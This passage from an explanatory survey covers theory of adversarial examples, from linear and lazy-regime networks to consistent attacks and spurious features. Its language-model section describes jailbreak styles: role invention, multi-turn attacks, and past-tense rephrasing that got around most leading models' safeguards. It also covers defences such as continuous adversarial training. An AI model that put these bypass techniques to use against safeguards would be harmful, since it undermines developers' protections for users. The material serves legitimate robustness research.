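Hayes argues that any positive weights are optimal in higher dimensions too, but accuracy depends on their relative sizes. For two coordinates with mean 1, weights of 1 and 0.1 give 86.3% accuracy, and equal weights give 92.1%. If the class centres are at 1 and 3, the classifier needs an intercept to put its boundary at 2, but training with the loss −yθx never learns one because the intercept's gradient, −y, averages to zero. Hayes points out that the hinge loss solves this problem.

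### Are linear classifiers fragile in the same way as networks?

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to many tiny changes adding up when a classifier is nearly linear and has many inputs. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that a linear classifier's output on the original input also grows with dimension. If every coordinate is equally informative at any dimension, the attack's effect on the output grows at the same rate as the output itself.

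Each argument is right under its own assumptions. In the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates, the mean of each coordinate shrinks like 3/√d as the dimension d grows, which keeps accuracy constant and makes the attack easier. If the mean stayed at 0.03, the adversary would need an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 to cancel the signal in any dimension.

Tanay and Griffin tested their objection by enlarging MNIST images of threes and sevens from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels. A linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes, but the ℓ2 change needed to fool it on 99% of test images rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the image width. Shafahi and colleagues later found similar scaling in adversarially trained networks.

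They also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 × 100 image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the noise and weights all the pixels on the right about equally. To reach the decision boundary, an attack must turn the right half grey, an ℓ2 change of about 35 that anyone would notice.

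Perturbations that fooled linear classifiers on MNIST were visible and resembled the average image of a three minus the average image of a seven, while those that fooled a deep network on ImageNet looked like faint random noise.

Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial examples arise when a boundary separates the classes correctly but lies too close to the data. Suppose all the data lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The boundary x₁ = 0 is at distance 1 from both points. The boundary x₁ + 10x₂ = 0 classifies them equally well but is only about 0.1 away, because it is tilted along x₂, a direction in which the data don't vary. In their experiments, weak regularisation let a linear classifier overfit by tilting its boundary this way, and strong regularisation brought it close to a classifier that picks the class with the nearest average.

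Linear models can therefore show one way a boundary can come too close to the data, but linearity alone doesn't explain the fragility of deep networks. Kernel classifiers may be a closer match. They compare an input with the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity, and can have curved boundaries. *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings* (Wang, 2021), an MIT thesis, found that kernel classifiers and neural networks are non-robust in similar ways. The thesis also gives theoretical evidence that standard and robust accuracy are more likely than not to favour different classifiers. It concludes that a learner should aim for robustness explicitly, through the choice of model or training objective.

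Tsilivis and Kempe provide more direct evidence for the similarity. They computed adversarial examples from a kernel that approximates a neural network, without training the network, and these examples also fooled trained networks.

### Networks that barely move from their starting weights

The kernel approximation is accurate in the lazy regime, where a network is very wide and its weights hardly change during training. The network's output is then almost linear in its weights, which makes it much easier to prove that training succeeds. But Wang, Mianjy and colleagues proved in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) that a two-layer ReLU network in this regime can't be robust.

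The network has m neurons with random starting weights, and its output is the sum of the neurons' signed outputs, divided by √m. The inputs are unit vectors.

1. At the start, the output has a size of about 1, but its gradient with respect to the input has a length on the order of √d, because each neuron has d random weights.
2. Training may move each neuron's weight vector by at most C/√m, for some constant C. The output can therefore change by at most m · (C/√m)/√m = C. This can be enough to fit the labels, but it leaves most of the random gradient in place.
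3. An ℓ2 step on the order of 1/√d along the gradient then changes the output by about 1, which is enough to flip the answer.

The proof also shows that the gradient stays nearly constant along this step. For any data distribution on the unit sphere, the robust error is at least 90% with high probability. Adversarial training can't bring the error below this bound while the weights stay this close to their initial values, because the theorem covers all such weights.

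In 2022 Wang, Mianjy and colleagues adversarially trained such networks to tell zeros from ones in MNIST, while keeping the weights near their starting values. With 1,000 neurons, robust accuracy fell sharply at a budget of about 5/√d, or 0.18 for full-size images. At a budget of 0.2, the networks became fully robust to the attack once the weight vectors could move further than about 25/√m. For 1,000 neurons that is 0.79, less than 3% of a typical weight vector's starting length, so the impossibility disappears after a fairly small move away from the lazy regime.

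These experiments are also far from meeting the theorem's formal conditions. The width must be at least d^2.4 and at most exponential in d^0.24. Ignoring constants, no width meets both conditions until d reaches about three million.

Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, reach a more favourable conclusion about the lazy regime. Their networks learn to predict a smooth function from noisy values. If training stops early enough, the average squared error under an ℓ2 attack of size r shrinks at the best possible rate,

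r² + n^(−2s/(2s + d)),

up to a constant factor, where n is the number of examples and s ≥ 1 measures how smooth the function is.

Hou and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem. They start with two copies of a random network and subtract one from the other, so their starting function has no random gradient for an adversary to exploit. They also hold the dimension fixed while the number of examples grows. Their guarantee can be very weak in high dimension. With d = 784 and s = 10, halving its second term takes about a trillion times as many examples.

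Stopping early matters because the training values contain noise. Hou and colleagues prove that the error under attack grows without limit if the network fits those values exactly. They also describe an estimator with spikes at the training points, whose ordinary error goes to zero even though its error under attack is infinite. The spikes are too narrow to affect the average error, but an adversary can move an input onto one.

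### Attacks that change the right answer

The r² term in that rate comes from how Hou and colleagues measure error, not from bad learning. They compare the prediction at the altered input with the right answer at the original one, so even the true function has an error when its value changes between the two. The usual robust error for classifiers has the same problem near a class boundary.

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) separates the two effects. In its model, the label depends on a true score ⟨w*, x⟩. An attack is consistent if it changes the classifier's answer but leaves the true score unchanged, so the perturbation must be perpendicular to w*.

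A consistent ℓ2 attack can exploit only the part of the classifier's weights that is perpendicular to w*. If the labels have no noise and α is the angle between the classifier's weights and w*, a consistent attack with budget ε does exactly as much damage as an ordinary attack with budget ε·sin α.

Suppose every coordinate of the input is standard normal and the ℓ2 budget is 0.5. The errors are:

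| Correlation with the true score (cos α) | Standard error | Robust error | Consistent robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14.4% | 40.6% | 24.5% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 38.3% | 7.9% |
| 1 (the true rule) | 0% | 38.3% | 0% |

As the classifier approaches the true rule, the consistent error falls to zero, but the robust error hardly improves because 38.3% of inputs lie within 0.5 of the true boundary. Similarly, Vilucchio and colleagues find that consistent robust error falls faster than ordinary robust error as the number of examples per dimension grows. The consistent error doesn't reach zero at any fixed ratio, because the learner can't recover w* exactly.

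This definition would change the conclusion about the example with 10,000 coordinates. The adversary there lowers the true score by pushing every coordinate against the label. An adversary limited to consistent attacks couldn't change the Bayes classifier's answer.

The definition is strict, however, because a perturbation can change the score without changing the correct label, for instance by making a clear photograph of a dog slightly less clear. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore treat the consistent error as a lower bound on a classifier's vulnerability to label-preserving attacks, and the ordinary robust error as an upper bound. For the true rule in the table, these bounds are 0% and 38.3%.

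The choice of error measure also affects conclusions about model size. In a second model, d hidden variables determine the label, the learner sees p noisy features, and the adversary changes the hidden variables. If p is larger than d, some features contain only noise, and the adversary can't exploit the weight a classifier puts on them. Vilucchio and colleagues find that extra features can improve overall robustness while making the classifier more vulnerable on some inputs. The trend depends on the error measure and can reverse when p is very large.

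### Robustness to one threat can weaken another

Most toy models assume that, apart from the attack, new data come from the same distribution as the training data. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) studies what happens when that assumption fails. In its linear model with Gaussian inputs, core features determine the right answer, while spurious features are only correlated with the core features. A photograph's background is often a spurious feature.

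Adversarial training can favour spurious features. Suppose the right answer is y = x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the training data. Linear models with weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) both predict perfectly. An ℓ2 attack of size ε can shift the first model's prediction by ε but the second's by only 0.71ε, so adversarial training favours the second. If x₂ later becomes independent of x₁, with both having mean 0 and variance 1, the first model still makes no errors, while the second has an average squared error of 0.5.

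Under an ℓ∞ budget, both pairs of weights allow a shift of ε, so splitting the weight has no benefit. The spurious feature helps only if its scale is larger. For example, if x₂ = 3x₁, weights of (0, ⅓) reduce the shift to ε/3. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in their model. ℓ1 and ℓ2 training increased reliance on spurious features, but ℓ∞ training did so only when those features had a larger scale.

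They then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks and found that these relied more on backgrounds than ordinary networks did, especially after ℓ2 training. On ImageNet-C, which adds blur and other corruptions but keeps the usual backgrounds, the adversarially trained networks lost about as much accuracy as their lower standard accuracy would predict. They lost more than predicted on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual settings. ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation, so backgrounds may not explain the whole loss.

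### Language models have no obvious norm ball

For image classifiers, restricting perturbations to a small norm ball is a rough way to keep the correct label the same. Rando and colleagues explain that the adversary needs some limit because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog isn't an interesting attack. They regard robustness within the ball as necessary but not sufficient for a secure classifier.

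A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content its developers tried to prevent. A limit on how much the attacker may change the input serves no purpose here, because the model should never produce such content, whatever the prompt. An attacker may rewrite the whole request, invent a role for the model to play or spread the attack over a long conversation. Schwinn and colleagues cite work in which just putting a harmful request in the past tense got around the safeguards of most leading models of the time.

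Text is also discrete. An attacker can replace one word with another but can't move a word by 0.01, so gradient methods work less well than on images. Schwinn and colleagues note that this undermines a standard check on experiments. An attack with no limit on its changes should always fool an image classifier, and if it doesn't, the attack is faulty. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without a limit, so their failure is only weak evidence that no harmful prompt exists.

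Norm-based theory still applies inside a language model, which converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. In continuous adversarial training, developers perturb these embeddings within an ℓ2 ball, which is much faster than searching for harmful text. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) ask why this training helps against text attacks.

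Fu and Wang study a linear transformer that learns regression tasks from examples in its input, after an embedding matrix transforms each example. Training perturbs the embeddings, while the test attack perturbs the last few examples before they are embedded. Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the error under attack that falls as the perturbations allowed in training get larger. The bound also depends on the embedding matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches different directions, and is best when none of them is very large or very small.

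The theorem motivated adding a penalty on the variance of the singular values when training real language models. Across six models and six jailbreak attacks, the penalty gave a better balance between robustness and usefulness. These experiments support the method more strongly than they support the explanation, because the theorem considers only attacks that make bounded changes to vectors, and a falling upper bound doesn't prove that the error itself falls.

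A proof that a model is safe within some distance of a prompt's embeddings would cover every text change whose embeddings stay within that distance. But replacing a token can move its embedding much further, and adding a suffix adds new embeddings instead of perturbing existing ones. Impossibility theorems transfer even less easily, because a harmful point may exist close to a prompt's embeddings without matching any text that an attacker can type.

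Researchers have also begun to use attack budgets other than norms. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) measures the length of the text an attacker adds, and argues from theory and experiments that training on short additions also protects against longer ones. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computation an attacker uses. This allows comparisons between very different attacks, but the paper doesn't test attacks designed for a particular defence, which would probably succeed with less computation.

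Schwinn and colleagues suggest a toy problem that needs no norm, in which developers train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a particular trigger. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists and could recognise success without judging whether a response is harmful. Schwinn and colleagues concede that such simplified problems may miss attacks on complete systems, which also include filters and monitoring.

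### Checking a theorem before applying it

A reader can test a toy-model theorem for these problems before applying it to a real system:

1. Compute the robust error of the true rule or the Bayes classifier. If it is already high, a trained classifier's high robust error doesn't show that learning failed.
2. Put realistic numbers into the conditions, including the dimension, network width and number of examples. If they don't fit, the theorem may still suggest a mechanism, but it gives no guarantee for that system.
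3. Find out what stays constant as the dimension grows. Holding accuracy constant can lead to a different conclusion from holding the signal in each coordinate constant.
4. Vary the loss, the starting weights and the stopping time in a small simulation. If the conclusion reverses, it depends on the training procedure as well as the data.
5. Compare the theorem's perturbations with what a real attacker can do. For a guarantee, look for real attacks outside the budget. For an impossibility result, check that an attacker could actually make the harmful change.
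6. Test the trained classifier on a threat that the theorem leaves out, such as a change of background.
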